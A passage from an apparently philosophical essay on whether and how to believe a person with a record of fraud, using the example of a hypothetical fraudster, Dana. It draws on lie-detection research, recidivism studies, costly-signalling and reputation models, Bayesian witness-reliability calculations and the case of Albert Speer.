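Woodard replies that private mistakes do call for a response. Marjorie has to regain trust in her own judgement, much as a teacher who keeps making logical errors in class will double-check his reasoning until his confidence returns. Woodard also thinks the objector confuses how people discover a mistake with what the mistake was. People usually demand apologies only from those they have caught, but nobody should apologise merely for getting caught. Someone who maliciously tries and fails to break a friend's vase should feel ashamed and resolve to do better even if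 the friend never learns of it and an apology might only cause distress. Woodard also denies that epistemic atonement must be purely epistemic. Giving testimony is partly an epistemic role, so making up for doing it badly is partly epistemic.

The other objection is that what Woodard describes isn't really atonement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the word comes from "at one", and its central idea is reconciling parties. If epistemic atonement only supplies evidence that someone is now reliable, any other evidence of her reliability would do instead. But such evidence can't replace an apology for a moral wrong. Even if Amir's friend knew for certain that Amir would never forget another promise, Amir would still owe an apology for the wait at the airport.

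Woodard answers that such other evidence is hard to come by, because it is difficult to find out what people believe without asking them, and harder to find out how they form their beliefs. She also thinks that atonement gives an assurance that impersonal evidence cannot. Bernice and Denise have equally bad track records, and strong impersonal evidence shows that both are now equally reliable. Bernice apologises and commits to doing better, while Denise does neither. Woodard thinks a hearer would be justified in trusting Bernice more.

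She concedes that if the hearer's total evidence, including the apology, showed that the two women were equally reliable, he ought to trust them equally. Atonement would still have other uses, such as showing respect for the norms Bernice had broken. But a hearer who just wants to know whether to believe someone should treat her atonement only as evidence. Denise may be fully reformed although she has never said so. If Dana's friend has good evidence from elsewhere that she has become honest, her failure to apologise to her investors gives him no reason to doubt her warning, however much she owes them an apology.

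### The circularity problem

Suppose Dana's friend asks her whether she has changed, and she says yes. Under Fricker's rule, a speaker's own testimony can't be the basis for considering her trustworthy, so Dana's answer doesn't count as evidence. After the fraud, her friend would have to know that she had changed before he could take her word for it, so his reasoning would be circular.

Relying on Dana's word is much less circular if she was convicted of assault rather than fraud. Her friend has little reason to doubt her sincerity, so if she tells him that she no longer loses her temper, he may well conclude that she believes it. She could still be mistaken, because a disposition covers situations she has not yet met, and she can't find out by introspection what she would do in all of them. Khoury and Matheson, in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, remark that it is often difficult to judge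 how much a person has changed, even when the person is oneself. Dana could be mistaken in the same way if her crime was fraud. A perfect lie detector could show only that she believed she had reformed, and people who relapse often believed that too.

"I have changed" combines several claims, and her friend can check some of them without her help. He can learn what she did from the court records and from the people she ruined. He can look up which businesses she has run since, although he won't find a fraud that nobody has discovered. He may be able to find out whether she has had access to other people's money and whether she was short of it herself, and her colleagues can describe how she behaved when she had a chance to cheat. But he can't look up why she behaved well or what she would do under a stronger temptation, so he has to infer both from everything else.

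Dana might try to help by describing her old fault in detail. She says she invented an auditor and sought out recently widowed investors because they asked fewer questions. She adds that she could never bear to admit a loss, so every bad month led to a new lie. Her friend finds the fake auditor and the widows in the trial record.

He has learned that she can tell the truth about herself when it is unflattering. This is only weak evidence that she has reformed, since a careful liar also tells the truth where she expects someone to check, and an unreformed fraudster knows how her fraud worked as well as a reformed one does. He would have learned more if her account had contradicted the record. If she had said that the widows came to her, for example, and the record showed that she had picked them from death notices, he would know that she was still deceiving other people or herself.

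The part about never admitting a loss is the most useful, even though the trial record can't confirm it. If that was the fault, it ought to show elsewhere in Dana's life, and her friend can watch what she does when she makes an expensive mistake at work or loses a bet. If she now reports her losses promptly, her conduct gives him evidence of a changed disposition. So a checkable account does not break the circle by itself, but it can direct him to evidence outside it. Such an account can also count against the claim of reform. If Dana explains that she stole to pay gambling debts, and the debts are gone but she still gambles, her incentives have changed, but her friend has good reason to expect more debts.

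Marjorie is better able than Dana to show that she has reformed. Woodard is right that habits of judgement are hard to observe, but a listener can ask Marjorie about an unfamiliar rumour and hear how she reasons about it. Good reasoning is difficult to fake, because anyone who can produce it on demand can reason well, even if she doesn't always bother to. Dana cannot demonstrate sincerity in this way, because a skilled liar can do everything an honest person does until a lie becomes worth telling.

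### Moral change and the link to the past offender

People who have changed sometimes say that they were a different person then. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives a sense in which this can be more than a figure of speech. He calls two stages of a life psychologically connected to the extent that direct links hold between them, such as a memory of an experience, an intention later carried out, or a lasting trait. Connectedness can fade to almost nothing over a long life, even though an unbroken chain of such links joins each year to the next. Parfit suggests treating a convict who is only weakly connected to the criminal as a later self, who resembles a sane accomplice. The later self deserves punishment in proportion to the connection, as an accomplice does in proportion to his complicity, and may deserve none if the connection is very weak.

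Khoury and Matheson apply the idea to blame. Their example is Leon, a ruthless conquistador who massacres the native inhabitants of an island when he is thirty. He has drunk from a well there that lets him live for centuries. His character changes gradually, as anyone's does, and at 530 he is psychologically just like a moral saint, with no memory of the massacre and none of the attitudes that led to it. He is still the same person on the leading theories of personal identity, but Khoury and Matheson argue that he is no longer blameworthy, because to blame someone is to attribute a flaw to him and Leon no longer has the flaw. They add that a wrongdoer can't reduce his blameworthiness just by doing some charity work. Such acts are only evidence of a change in his beliefs, desires and concerns, and he can't alter those at will.

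Clarke, in *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?*, argues that blameworthiness never fades. He holds that whoever is guilty of an offence is to blame for it, and that nobody can truthfully say "I was guilty of that offence, but I am no longer guilty of it". Many people seem to agree, at least about quick conversions. *Does Division Multiply Desert?* imagines a murderer who thinks deeply about his crime and becomes virtuous within a week, and notes that many would still want him punished. Mott, in *Statutes of limitations and personal identity*, asked 275 people whether it was right to punish a man whom a security video had caught driving drunk, and varied the time before the police found the video from one day to thirty years. Support for punishment fell as the delay grew, however, partly because respondents thought the man less connected to his earlier self.

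Dana's friend doesn't have to take a side in this dispute. Parfit points out that the decision whether to reform or detain a convict "turns upon his present state", and so does the decision whether to believe Dana. If Clarke is right, Dana may be blameworthy for the rest of her life and still be perfectly honest. If Khoury and Matheson are right, her blameworthiness depends on psychological features that may include the ones her friend cares about, but it could still be a poor guide to them. She might emigrate, take up a religion, forget most of her former life and go on cheating people. She would then be only weakly connected to the woman who ran the fraud, but no more truthful. Or she might keep her memories, tastes, friends and temper, and lose only her willingness to deceive people for money. Khoury and Matheson leave open which connections matter for blame, but her willingness to deceive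 matters far more than the rest when her friend is judging her warning about the pension scheme.

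## What counts as evidence of reform

Dana's friend can't observe her willingness to deceive people, so he has to infer it from what she does. An act is evidence of reform to the degree that a reformed agent is likelier to do it than an unreformed one. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(act if reformed) / P(act if unreformed).

An act with a ratio of 1, however moving, should not change his estimate of the probability that Dana has reformed, and an act with a ratio below 1 should lower it. If he starts at 50 per cent, a ratio of 1.1 should raise his estimate to about 52 per cent, and a ratio of 10 should raise it to about 91 per cent.

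Dana's failure to do something can also be evidence. If 90 per cent of reformed fraudsters apologise to their victims, and 80 per cent of unreformed ones do so on their lawyers' advice, an apology from Dana has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. A failure to apologise has a ratio of 10/20, or 0.5, so it should change her friend's estimate considerably more. It wouldn't settle the matter, since on these figures one in ten reformed fraudsters never apologises.

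People easily forget the ratio's denominator, which is how likely the evidence would be if the person had not reformed. A reformed Dana might well cry when she talks about her investors. Someone who sees her cry may conclude that she has reformed without asking how many unreformed fraudsters would cry too.

### Words and visible remorse

Dana's statement that she has changed has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and most of Woodard's strategies for atonement are only slightly better evidence when a practised liar uses them. Research on lie detection suggests that her friend is unlikely to learn much more from how she speaks than from what she says.

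*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. They were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They believed 61 per cent of the true statements and about 52 per cent of the lies, so a true statement was roughly 1.17 times as likely to be believed as a lie. Someone who thought a statement equally likely to be true or false should therefore, after getting an impression of honesty, put the chance that it is true at about 54 per cent.

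Most of that small advantage came from listening. Judges who saw a silent video were right 50.5 per cent of the time, and they did better with even a written transcript. Speakers with a special reason to want to be believed also looked less honest. In silent videos, judges believed 47 per cent of them, compared with 54 per cent of other speakers. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine liars as anxious and guilt-ridden, and that anyone afraid of being disbelieved may look the same way. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a later set of meta-analyses, found that people also strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent. Someone who has reformed but is flustered could therefore easily seem less honest than a fluent swindler.

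According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found that individual judges differed little in how accurately they could tell lies from truth, and that experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

Dana's friend is in a somewhat different position from the people in these experiments, who typically heard a stranger speak for less than a minute, often about something unimportant. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge already knew the speaker. When researchers let judges see the speaker beforehand, accuracy rose from about 52 to 56 per cent. Years of friendship might help more. But judges were also more willing to believe speakers they had seen before, and some of Dana's investors presumably thought they knew her well.

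Remorse is harder still to read. Observers who expect both liars and penitents to look tormented will watch for much the same signs in each. Greberman and Berryessa (2025) describe remorse in court as an emotion that can convey empathy and growth, or manipulation and selfishness. The legal scholar Susan Bandes has argued that a defendant's failure to show remorse is one of the most powerful influences on sentencing. Yet according to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of her work, *Susan A. Bandes*, there is no evidence that jurors or other decision-makers can evaluate remorse. The abstract of her chapter in the American Judges Association's *Remorse & Judging* (2020) says that judges rely on demeanour, body language and the defendant's own statement before sentencing, and apply unstated rules about what counts as remorse. Judges also rarely get to learn from their mistakes, because no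 one later brings them proof of what the defendant felt.

There is little evidence that offenders who feel remorse are more likely to obey the law afterwards, so even a judge who could detect remorse perfectly could not tell from it whether an offender had reformed.

### Costly signals

If claims of reform are easy to make, Dana could instead send a costly signal, an act that is evidence of a trait because agents without the trait would find it too burdensome to perform. The signal works only if a reformed agent would find the act worth the burden and an unreformed agent would not.

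Suppose Dana wants a bookkeeping job that is worth £40,000 to her, and the employer will consider her only if she first repays £60,000 to her victims. If she hasn't reformed, the deal would leave her £20,000 worse off, so she turns it down. If she has reformed, her victims getting their money back is also worth £30,000 to her. Together, the job and the repayment are then worth £70,000 to her, so she pays the £60,000 and takes the job. The employer can therefore tell whether she has reformed by whether she pays.

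Small changes to the example ruin this. If Dana still has two million pounds hidden from the fraud, she will hardly miss £60,000, and she may pay it whether or not she has reformed. A cost that the agent can easily bear separates no one. The employer would therefore need to know what she owns as well as what she paid, and whose money she paid with. (Sham funds often pay their early investors punctually, using the money of later ones.)

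The employer may also have underestimated what the job is worth to a thief. If a bookkeeper at the firm could steal £300,000, an unreformed Dana stands to gain £340,000, so she would still profit after repaying £60,000. This problem is peculiar to signals of trustworthiness, because trust is usually worth most to the person who means to abuse it. The employer can address it by limiting the money she handles to £5,000. Repayment then becomes a good signal again, since an unreformed Dana would be paying £60,000 to gain £45,000.

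A signal also loses value once people know it is rewarded. Henry (2024), in *Judging Remorse in Criminal Sentencing, Susan Bandes, Law and Emotions*, notes that the law looks for remorse in the parole process as well as at sentencing. A prisoner who weeps in his cell, with nothing to gain by it, gives some evidence about what he feels. But once prisoners know that a parole board wants to see remorse, those who want to go home will try to show it, since an hour of contrition may bring them a year of freedom. The board then learns mostly who failed to show remorse, and some of those prisoners may be innocent or inarticulate.

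Something similar may happen with certificates and references. *Criminal Records, Positive Credentials and Recidivism* examined just over 1,000 background checks on people seeking health-care work in the United States who were initially refused clearance and asked for reconsideration, submitting evidence of rehabilitation. Applicants who had recommendations from former employers or had completed programmes were more likely to be cleared. But no kind of evidence they submitted was associated with a lower rate of reoffending.

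This finding does not prove that references are worthless, because everyone in the sample had contested a refusal. The study suggests that such persistence may itself be a sign of rehabilitation. If so, most of the people with the poorest prospects had dropped out before anyone compared references. The finding does suggest that the officials were giving weight to references that did not help them distinguish between the applicants who persisted.

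Disclosure against interest can be much stronger evidence. Dana might tell the police about forty investors whom the original investigation missed, knowing that she could face a second trial. If 20 per cent of reformed fraudsters would do this but only 1 per cent of unreformed ones would, the likelihood ratio is 20. Her silence would have a ratio of 80/99, or about 0.8, so her friend should treat it as only weak evidence that she hasn't reformed. Nearly everyone apologises, so only the absence of an apology is informative.

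The friend would have to check that the disclosure was against the offender's interest. If the police were about to find the forty investors anyway, she gave up nothing by confessing and may have earned a lighter sentence. A confession can also protect a larger secret. If she had four hundred victims, admitting to forty could make her seem to have nothing left to hide.

### Conduct when nobody is checking

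How Dana behaves when she thinks nobody will find out is better evidence than anything she does for an audience. Her friend can use that evidence only if it comes to light, either because someone saw her without her knowledge or because a record turned up later. For instance, a client may discover that he overpaid her years ago and that she corrected the error in the accounts without mentioning it.

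If Dana suspected that the overpayment was a test, returning it is weak evidence of reform, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. An experienced fraudster has more reason than most people to suspect tests, and she knows that returning a small sum is a good way to get access to a large one. For her honesty to be strong evidence, the temptation must be large enough that an unreformed Dana would probably have given in, and it should resemble the one she gave in to before. Turning down £20 when she is comfortably off shows very little. It would show a great deal if she spent a year in debt with sole charge of an unaudited account and took nothing.

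Resisting several modest temptations can be much stronger evidence of reform than resisting one. Suppose an unreformed Dana would give in to each temptation 30 per cent of the time and a reformed Dana 2 per cent of the time. Resisting one has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.70, or 1.4, in favour of reform. Resisting ten has a ratio of about 29 if her choices are independent of one another. But a patient fraudster's choices aren't independent, because she may resist all ten while waiting for a bigger one. In that case, resisting ten is little better evidence than resisting one.

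### Time without relapse

Most evidence of reform is less dramatic than this, such as Dana going years without getting into trouble. Criminologists have measured how well such years predict whether someone will be arrested again.

Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, obtained the records of more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest was in New York State in 1980. They concentrated on those who were 16, 18 or 20 at the time. For each year afterwards, they took the people who had so far stayed clear of arrest and calculated the proportion who were then arrested for anything except drunk driving. They then found the point at which this risk fell to that of the general population of the same age. The number of years it took depended on the offence and on the offender's age:

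| First arrest for | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The general population is an undemanding standard, because it includes people who are still committing crimes. When past arrestees' risk of arrest fell to the general population's level, it was still about 10 per cent a year. Blumstein and Nakamura therefore also compared them with people who had never been arrested. The past arrestees' risk came close to that of this group but stayed above it, so an employer has to decide how much extra risk to accept. If the limit is five percentage points a year, someone first arrested at 18 reaches it after 4.8 years for a property crime and 8.0 years for a violent one. These times are probably somewhat too short, since the New York records did not include arrests in other states.

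*Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2012) repeated the work with later New York cohorts and with offenders from Florida and Illinois. The yearly risk of arrest fell to 10 per cent after 4 to 7 years for violent offenders and 3 to 4 years for property offenders. It fell to 3 per cent after 11 to 15 years for violent offenders and 8 to 11 years for property offenders.

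RAND's *Resetting the Record* (2024) calls the time since a person's last conviction the single most reliable factor in predicting future behaviour. *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) analysed the convictions of more than a million people in North Carolina. Most had no further conviction, and after enough time without one, even those who had started in the highest-risk group came to resemble those who had started in the lowest. *Safe to Hire* (Chase, Bushway and colleagues, 2026) considers whether statistical models could assess job candidates with criminal records more accurately and fairly than current methods do.

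Among offenders who avoid rearrest, the average risk of arrest can fall over time even if nobody changes. If 50 of 100 first offenders have a constant 30 per cent chance of arrest each year and the other 50 have a constant 2 per cent chance, the average risk in the first year is 16 per cent. After five years, about 8 of the high-risk offenders and 45 of the low-risk ones have not been arrested. The average risk among those who remain is 6.4 per cent, because most of the high-risk offenders have been arrested and are no longer counted. Blumstein and Nakamura suggest that the real figures reflect both this process and genuine change, in which living without crime strengthens a person's commitment to it.

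An employer who only wants to avoid hiring a thief doesn't need to know whether an applicant has reformed or never had much tendency to steal. Dana's friend mostly doesn't need to know this about her either, since he would be just as safe if the fraud had been out of character from the start. But if he wants to know whether she has reformed, ten years without another offence aren't enough, because she may never have had much tendency to steal or may have lacked the opportunity.

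These studies measure desistance, not truthfulness. Blumstein and Nakamura explicitly set aside whether a criminal record shows a lack of good character. They count fraud as a property crime, along with burglary, car theft and other offences that need not involve a lie. People can also deceive others for years without committing a crime, and those who do commit fraud may not get caught. If an unreformed Dana would have gone back to running sham funds, with a 50% chance of being arrested within ten years, her ten years without an arrest have a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of reform. If she would only have taken hidden commissions and told lies that break no law, the ratio is close to 1.

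The figures can even mislead someone deciding when to believe a speaker again. Violent offenders take longer than property offenders to reach a low risk of arrest, but a violent record damages credibility less than a property record does. These studies don't measure how long it takes for a former liar's word to become as reliable as anyone else's.

### The case of Albert Speer

Albert Speer was Hitler's architect and later his minister of armaments. At the Nuremberg trial of 1945–46, he accepted general responsibility, as a member of the government, for what had happened under Hitler, but denied any personal knowledge of the atrocities. The tribunal convicted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity and acquitted him on the other two counts, according to the Holocaust History Project's *Albert Speer's Edifice of Lies* (2011). It sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

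Albert Speer's admission earned him a reputation as "the good Nazi", and he became a valued witness to the regime. In a statement written after the trial, which appears in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Trials*, he cites the diary of his fellow defendant Hans Frank as proof that the Nazis had killed nearly all the Jews of Poland. He adds that another defendant, Baldur von Schirach, confirmed hearing Heinrich Himmler speak openly at Posen on 6 October 1943 about the killing of the Jews.

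Speer had also given a speech at Posen that same morning. In 1971 the historian Erich Goldhagen published an article disputing Speer's claim that he had been an unknowing accomplice. Speer insisted that he had left before Himmler spoke. But that year he wrote to Hélène Jeanty, the widow of a Belgian resistance leader, that there was no doubt he had been present when Himmler announced that all Jews would be killed. The Week's *Nazi lies* reported this after the letter came to light.

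Speer had misled people about this very subject, so his letter needs the same scrutiny as everything else he said. It is fairly credible, because he had a strong interest in denying that he was in the room, and he would have been much less likely to write that he was there if he had left early than if he had stayed. Mail & Guardian's *Letter proves Speer knew of Holocaust plan* (2007) also says that his story of leaving early probably saved him from execution. That seems doubtful, because the dispute about Posen began only in 1971. At Nuremberg it was his general denial of knowledge that could have helped him.

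Speer did well on the weaker tests. He said he was responsible, and he convinced many people that he was sorry. He also did nothing similar again, but he was in prison for the two decades after the war and had no prospect of another ministerial post, so his later conduct was very little evidence that he had reformed.

Speer's acceptance of responsibility looked too risky to fake, since he was on trial for his life. But the prosecutors already knew that he had been a minister. An unreformed man might have calculated that a dignified admission of what everyone knew would set him apart from the other defendants and make his denials easier to believe. Admitting that he knew about the extermination would have been far more damaging, and he did not admit it. A hearer who applied the test of disclosure against interest would have looked for something Speer revealed about himself that the prosecution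 could not have shown without him, and would have found nothing about what he knew.

Speer's statements about the Nazi regime deserved more belief than his statements about himself. Frank's diary supported what Speer said about the murder of the Polish Jews, and by then Speer had little to gain from denying it. People were wrong to extend that credibility to his account of what he had known, where he had a great deal to lose. He may have sincerely rejected Nazism and still lied about this. After 1945 he was tempted to improve his own past whenever someone asked what he had known, and in public he gave in. He was exposed by what he wrote privately to Jeanty, when he had no reason to expect it to become public. That evidence did not come to light until 2007.

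## Combining the record, the evidence of reform and the statement

Dana's friend wants to know how likely the pension scheme is to be fraudulent, given her fraud conviction, whatever signs of reform he has seen, and her warning. He can work this out in two steps, first revising his view of Dana and then his view of the scheme. Some philosophers have moral objections to judging a person this way, and the numbers below are only illustrations, but the calculation makes it easier to see which facts about Dana matter most.

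### The calculation

Let r be the probability that Dana has reformed, judging by her record alone. A reformed Dana would show a certain sign of reform, such as an apology, with probability s, and an unreformed Dana would show it with probability t. After seeing the sign, the friend should replace r with

r′ = rs / (rs + (1 − r)t).

Now let p be the probability that the scheme is fraudulent, judged without Dana's warning. The friend doesn't know whether he is listening to a reformed or an unreformed Dana, so he has to average over the two:

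- P(warning if fraud) = r′ × P(reformed Dana warns if fraud) + (1 − r′) × P(unreformed Dana warns if fraud)
- P(warning if no fraud) = r′ × P(reformed Dana warns if no fraud) + (1 − r′) × P(unreformed Dana warns if no fraud)

After hearing the warning, he should replace p with

p′ = p × P(warning if fraud) / (p × P(warning if fraud) + (1 − p) × P(warning if no fraud)).

This assumes that, before Dana speaks, whether she has reformed is independent of whether the scheme is fraudulent. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) defends the same assumption for most claims. Whether vaccines cause autism, for example, has no effect on the character of the person who says they do. The paper makes an exception for some claims about human psychology, because if people in general suffer from confirmation bias, the person who reports this probably does too. The assumption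 would also fail if the scheme were Dana's own, because she is more likely to run a fraudulent scheme if she has not reformed.

The calculation also assumes that the sign of reform affects the friend's trust in the warning only by changing how likely he thinks it is that Dana has reformed. That assumption would be false if the sign were her refusal of a bribe from the promoters of a rival scheme, because the refusal would also suggest that she wasn't working for them.

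Suppose the friend starts with r at 0.3. A reformed Dana would apologise to her investors with probability 0.9 and an unreformed one with probability 0.7, so an apology raises r only to 0.27/0.76, or about 0.36. Suppose he instead learns that she refused a bribe when she didn't know anyone was watching. A reformed Dana would refuse with probability 0.8 and an unreformed one with probability 0.1, so r rises to 0.24/0.31, or about 0.77.

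Before Dana speaks, the friend thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the scheme is fraudulent. A reformed Dana would warn him with probability 0.9 if it was and 0.05 if it wasn't, since she could make an honest mistake. An unreformed Dana profits from a rival scheme, so she would warn him with probability 0.6 either way. After the apology, the probability of a warning is therefore 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.6, or about 0.71, if the scheme is fraudulent, and 0.36 × 0.05 + 0.64 × 0.6, or about 0.40, if it is not. Because these probabilities are close, the warning raises the probability of fraud only from 20 to about 30 per cent. After the refused bribe, the warning raises it to 54 per cent. If the friend were certain that Dana had reformed, the warning would raise it to 82 per cent.

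The remaining doubt about reform limits what Dana can prove by saying something. Even if a reformed Dana never made a mistake, her warning could raise the probability of fraud to only 32 per cent after the apology and 63 per cent after the refused bribe. Nor would it help her to repeat the warning or swear to it, if an unreformed Dana would do the same. In general, if an unreformed speaker would make a statement with probability u whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio of the statement can never exceed

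1 + r / ((1 − r)u).

The limit is low when u is high, but a statement can still be strong evidence if an unreformed speaker would hardly ever make it, as with Speer's private letter about Posen.

The starting value of r is partly a guess, and it affects the result considerably, so two friends could both reason correctly and still reach different probabilities. A more generous friend who started at 0.6 would put the probability of fraud at 70 per cent instead of 54 after the refused bribe and the warning.

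### Her stake and a second witness

Suppose the friend discovers that Dana has no connection with the rival scheme after all. An unreformed Dana would then have much less reason to invent a warning, so let her give one with probability 0.6 if the scheme is fraudulent and 0.1 if it is not. Or suppose that she does have the stake, but that an accountant who has never met her inspects the scheme and also warns the friend. The accountant would do this with probability 0.7 if the scheme was fraudulent and 0.1 if it was not. The probability of fraud after the warnings is then:

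| Evidence of reform | Probability of reform before the warning | Dana warns, with a stake | Dana warns, without a stake | Dana warns with a stake, and the accountant agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 28% | 67% | 74% |
| Apology | 36% | 30% | 68% | 75% |
| Refused bribe | 77% | 54% | 77% | 89% |
| Certainty of reform | 100% | 82% | 82% | 97% |

On these numbers, the friend would learn more from finding out that Dana has no stake than that she refused a bribe. If she has no stake, her warning would raise the probability of fraud to 60 per cent even if he were certain that she had not reformed. Evidence of reform also matters less in that case. The refused bribe adds 26 percentage points when she has a stake and only 10 when she doesn't. It is usually easier to find out who is paying someone than whether her character has changed, so the friend should probably check for a stake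 first.

The accountant's agreement is valuable only if it is independent of Dana's warning, meaning that her warning would not make him more likely to give a false one. If he became suspicious because Dana spoke to him, a lie from her could produce both warnings, and his would add much less evidence.

### What the statement shows about the speaker

Dana's warning is also evidence about whether she has reformed. Since the scheme is probably honest, a reformed Dana would have warned the friend with a probability of only 0.22 (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05), while an unreformed Dana would have done so with a probability of 0.6. The warning therefore lowers the probability that she has reformed from 77 to 56 per cent. The 54 per cent chance of fraud already takes this into account, so the friend shouldn't reduce it further.

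Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a well-known model of witness reliability in 2003 that works in much the same way. As Merdes and colleagues describe it, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which affirms a claim with some fixed probability a, whether or not the claim is true. If r is now the probability that the source is reliable and p is the probability of the claim, then a report that the claim is true changes r to

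r′ = pr / (pr + (1 − r)a).

The report lowers r if p is less than a, and raises it if p is greater. An unreformed Dana is a randomiser with a = 0.6, and a reformed Dana is like Bovens and Hartmann's reliable source, except that she sometimes makes mistakes.

An implausible claim can badly damage the speaker's credibility and still be evidence for what she says. If the friend had thought there was only a 2 per cent chance that the scheme was fraudulent, Dana's warning would have lowered the probability that she had reformed from 77 to 28 per cent, but raised the probability of fraud from 2 to 9 per cent. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, notes that testimony can substantially confirm a claim even when it lowers the witness's credibility. She adds that a claim doesn't lower a witness's credibility if it is improbable only because it is specific, like the report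 of a winning lottery number. If Dana said that the scheme held exactly £4,718,236, the friend would previously have given that figure almost no chance, but a liar would have been no more likely to invent it than an honest person to report it.

If the regulator later proves that the scheme is fraudulent, the probability that Dana has reformed rises to 84 per cent, compared with 77 per cent before she spoke. The gain is small because an unreformed Dana might well have given the same warning for the sake of her commission. If the scheme turns out to be honest, the probability falls to 22 per cent.

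The accountant's agreement has a similar but weaker effect to that of the regulator's proof, raising the probability that Dana has reformed from 56 back up to 77 per cent. This illustrates McGrew's point that independent witnesses who agree can "give back" credibility that one of them has lost. In such cases, Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts a path that Madsen describes as U-shaped. An odd claim can gain more from agreement than an ordinary one, which *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book, calls "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. If Dana and the accountant both say that the scheme's auditor is a retired dentist in Malta, they are unlikely to have invented the same story independently.

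Judging Dana by how well her warning fits what the friend already thinks is risky. If he is wrong about the scheme, he will trust her less for telling him the truth, and may then ignore her next warning too. Merdes and colleagues distinguish this method from checking a source's past statements against known outcomes. They argue that neither Bovens and Hartmann's model nor Erik Olsson's rival model solves the basic problem of learning from a source of unknown reliability. Olsson's model allows a source to be systematically wrong, so that a report can count as evidence against what it asserts. Under that model, a hearer who starts out suspicious enough could treat everything Dana says as a reason to believe the opposite. That would be a mistake in this example, since even an unreformed Dana would give the warning as often when it was true as when it was false.

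A hearer can also easily lose information between one statement and the next. After the warning, the friend's opinions about Dana and about the scheme are no longer independent, because she is much more likely to have reformed if the scheme is fraudulent than if it is honest. If he remembers only that he is 56 per cent sure that Dana has reformed and 54 per cent sure that the scheme is fraudulent, he won't see that the accountant's report should improve his opinion of her. Merdes and colleagues point out that a hearer who updates this way can reach different conclusions from the same reports if they arrive in a different order.

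### Stakes higher than those already tested

Checking Dana's statements against outcomes works well if she lies at random, but she may choose when to lie. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), a listener has to decide whether to trust a speaker who may be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the listener to get things wrong. The listener learns afterwards whether each statement was true, so a single lie exposes the enemy. The enemy therefore tells the truth while the stakes are low and lies once they are high enough. For example, if she could gain £1,000 by lying this year or £100,000 by lying next year, she would do better to tell the truth this year so that the listener still believes her next year.

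The listener may learn nothing from the enemy's good conduct while it lasts. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, work through a similar example with five rounds. In each round, a board appoints either a safe candidate, who is worth 0.5 to it, or a risky one, who is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he doesn't. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the risky candidate shares its aims. If he doesn't, he still follows the board's policy for the first three rounds, because he wants to keep the job. The board appoints him each time, and after three rounds of good conduct it should still think the chance is one in three. In the fourth round, a candidate who doesn't share the board's aims follows his own preference half the time, so good conduct in that round raises the chance to one in two. In the last round he no longer has a reason to protect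 his reputation, so he does what he likes.

The board is right to appoint him in the early rounds, since it gets excellent service from him whether or not he shares its aims. It can rely on his interest in being reappointed without trusting him. Because the stakes in this example never rise, it also shows that the approaching end of a relationship can by itself make a good record worthless. If Dana is about to emigrate, her friend should be more careful about her last piece of advice than about her earlier advice.

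People do tell the truth to gain trust and then lie when more is at stake, and this tactic can work. Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, had pairs of people play a game of twenty rounds in which the fifth counted for more than the others. In each round, one player reported a fact to the other, who stated a belief about it and then learned whether the report was a lie. Some senders always told the truth, while others had interests opposed to the receiver's. In several versions of the game, about a quarter of the time, the opposed senders told the truth until the fifth round and then lied, which earned them more than the other tactics observed. Most receivers were not cautious in the fifth round if they had not yet caught the sender in a lie.

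Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Dana has reformed, a 35 per cent chance that she is an impulsive thief and a 35 per cent chance that she is a patient one. A reformed Dana resists any temptation with probability 0.98. An impulsive thief resists a small temptation with probability 0.7, and a patient thief always resists small ones. Either kind of thief would take a large sum. After Dana has resisted ten small temptations, her employer can almost rule out that she is an impulsive thief, and can be 99 per cent sure that she will resist an eleventh. But the probability that she has reformed has risen only to 41 per cent, and the probability that she would resist a large temptation is about 40 per cent.

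A clean run is therefore good evidence of how Dana will behave at stakes she has already faced, but much weaker evidence of how she will behave at larger ones. How much weaker depends on how likely she is to be a patient thief, which the employer can't tell from the run. The employer can learn more by raising the stakes gradually, from £5,000 to £10,000 and then £20,000, because some patient thieves will steal at each step. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find a similar pattern in a model where the listener, not the speaker, may have a hidden bias. The stakes start small and grow at a rate that leaves a biased listener indifferent between behaving well and revealing her bias, and each round of good behaviour improves her reputation. The employer would still have to stop at a sum the firm could afford to lose.

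Advice about investments is harder to test in this way, because honest advisers are often wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to speakers whose private information is imperfect. An opportunist can then mislead the market repeatedly without anyone ever fully finding her out, because each false statement could have been an honest mistake. If Dana predicts that a share will rise and it falls, her friend learns much less about her than from discovering that an auditor she mentioned doesn't exist.

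### How sure the friend has to be

Whether a 54 per cent chance of fraud is enough for the friend to act on depends on what he is thinking of doing. Let F be the cost of acting on a statement that is false, and M the cost of ignoring one that is true. He should act when the probability that it is true is greater than

F / (F + M).

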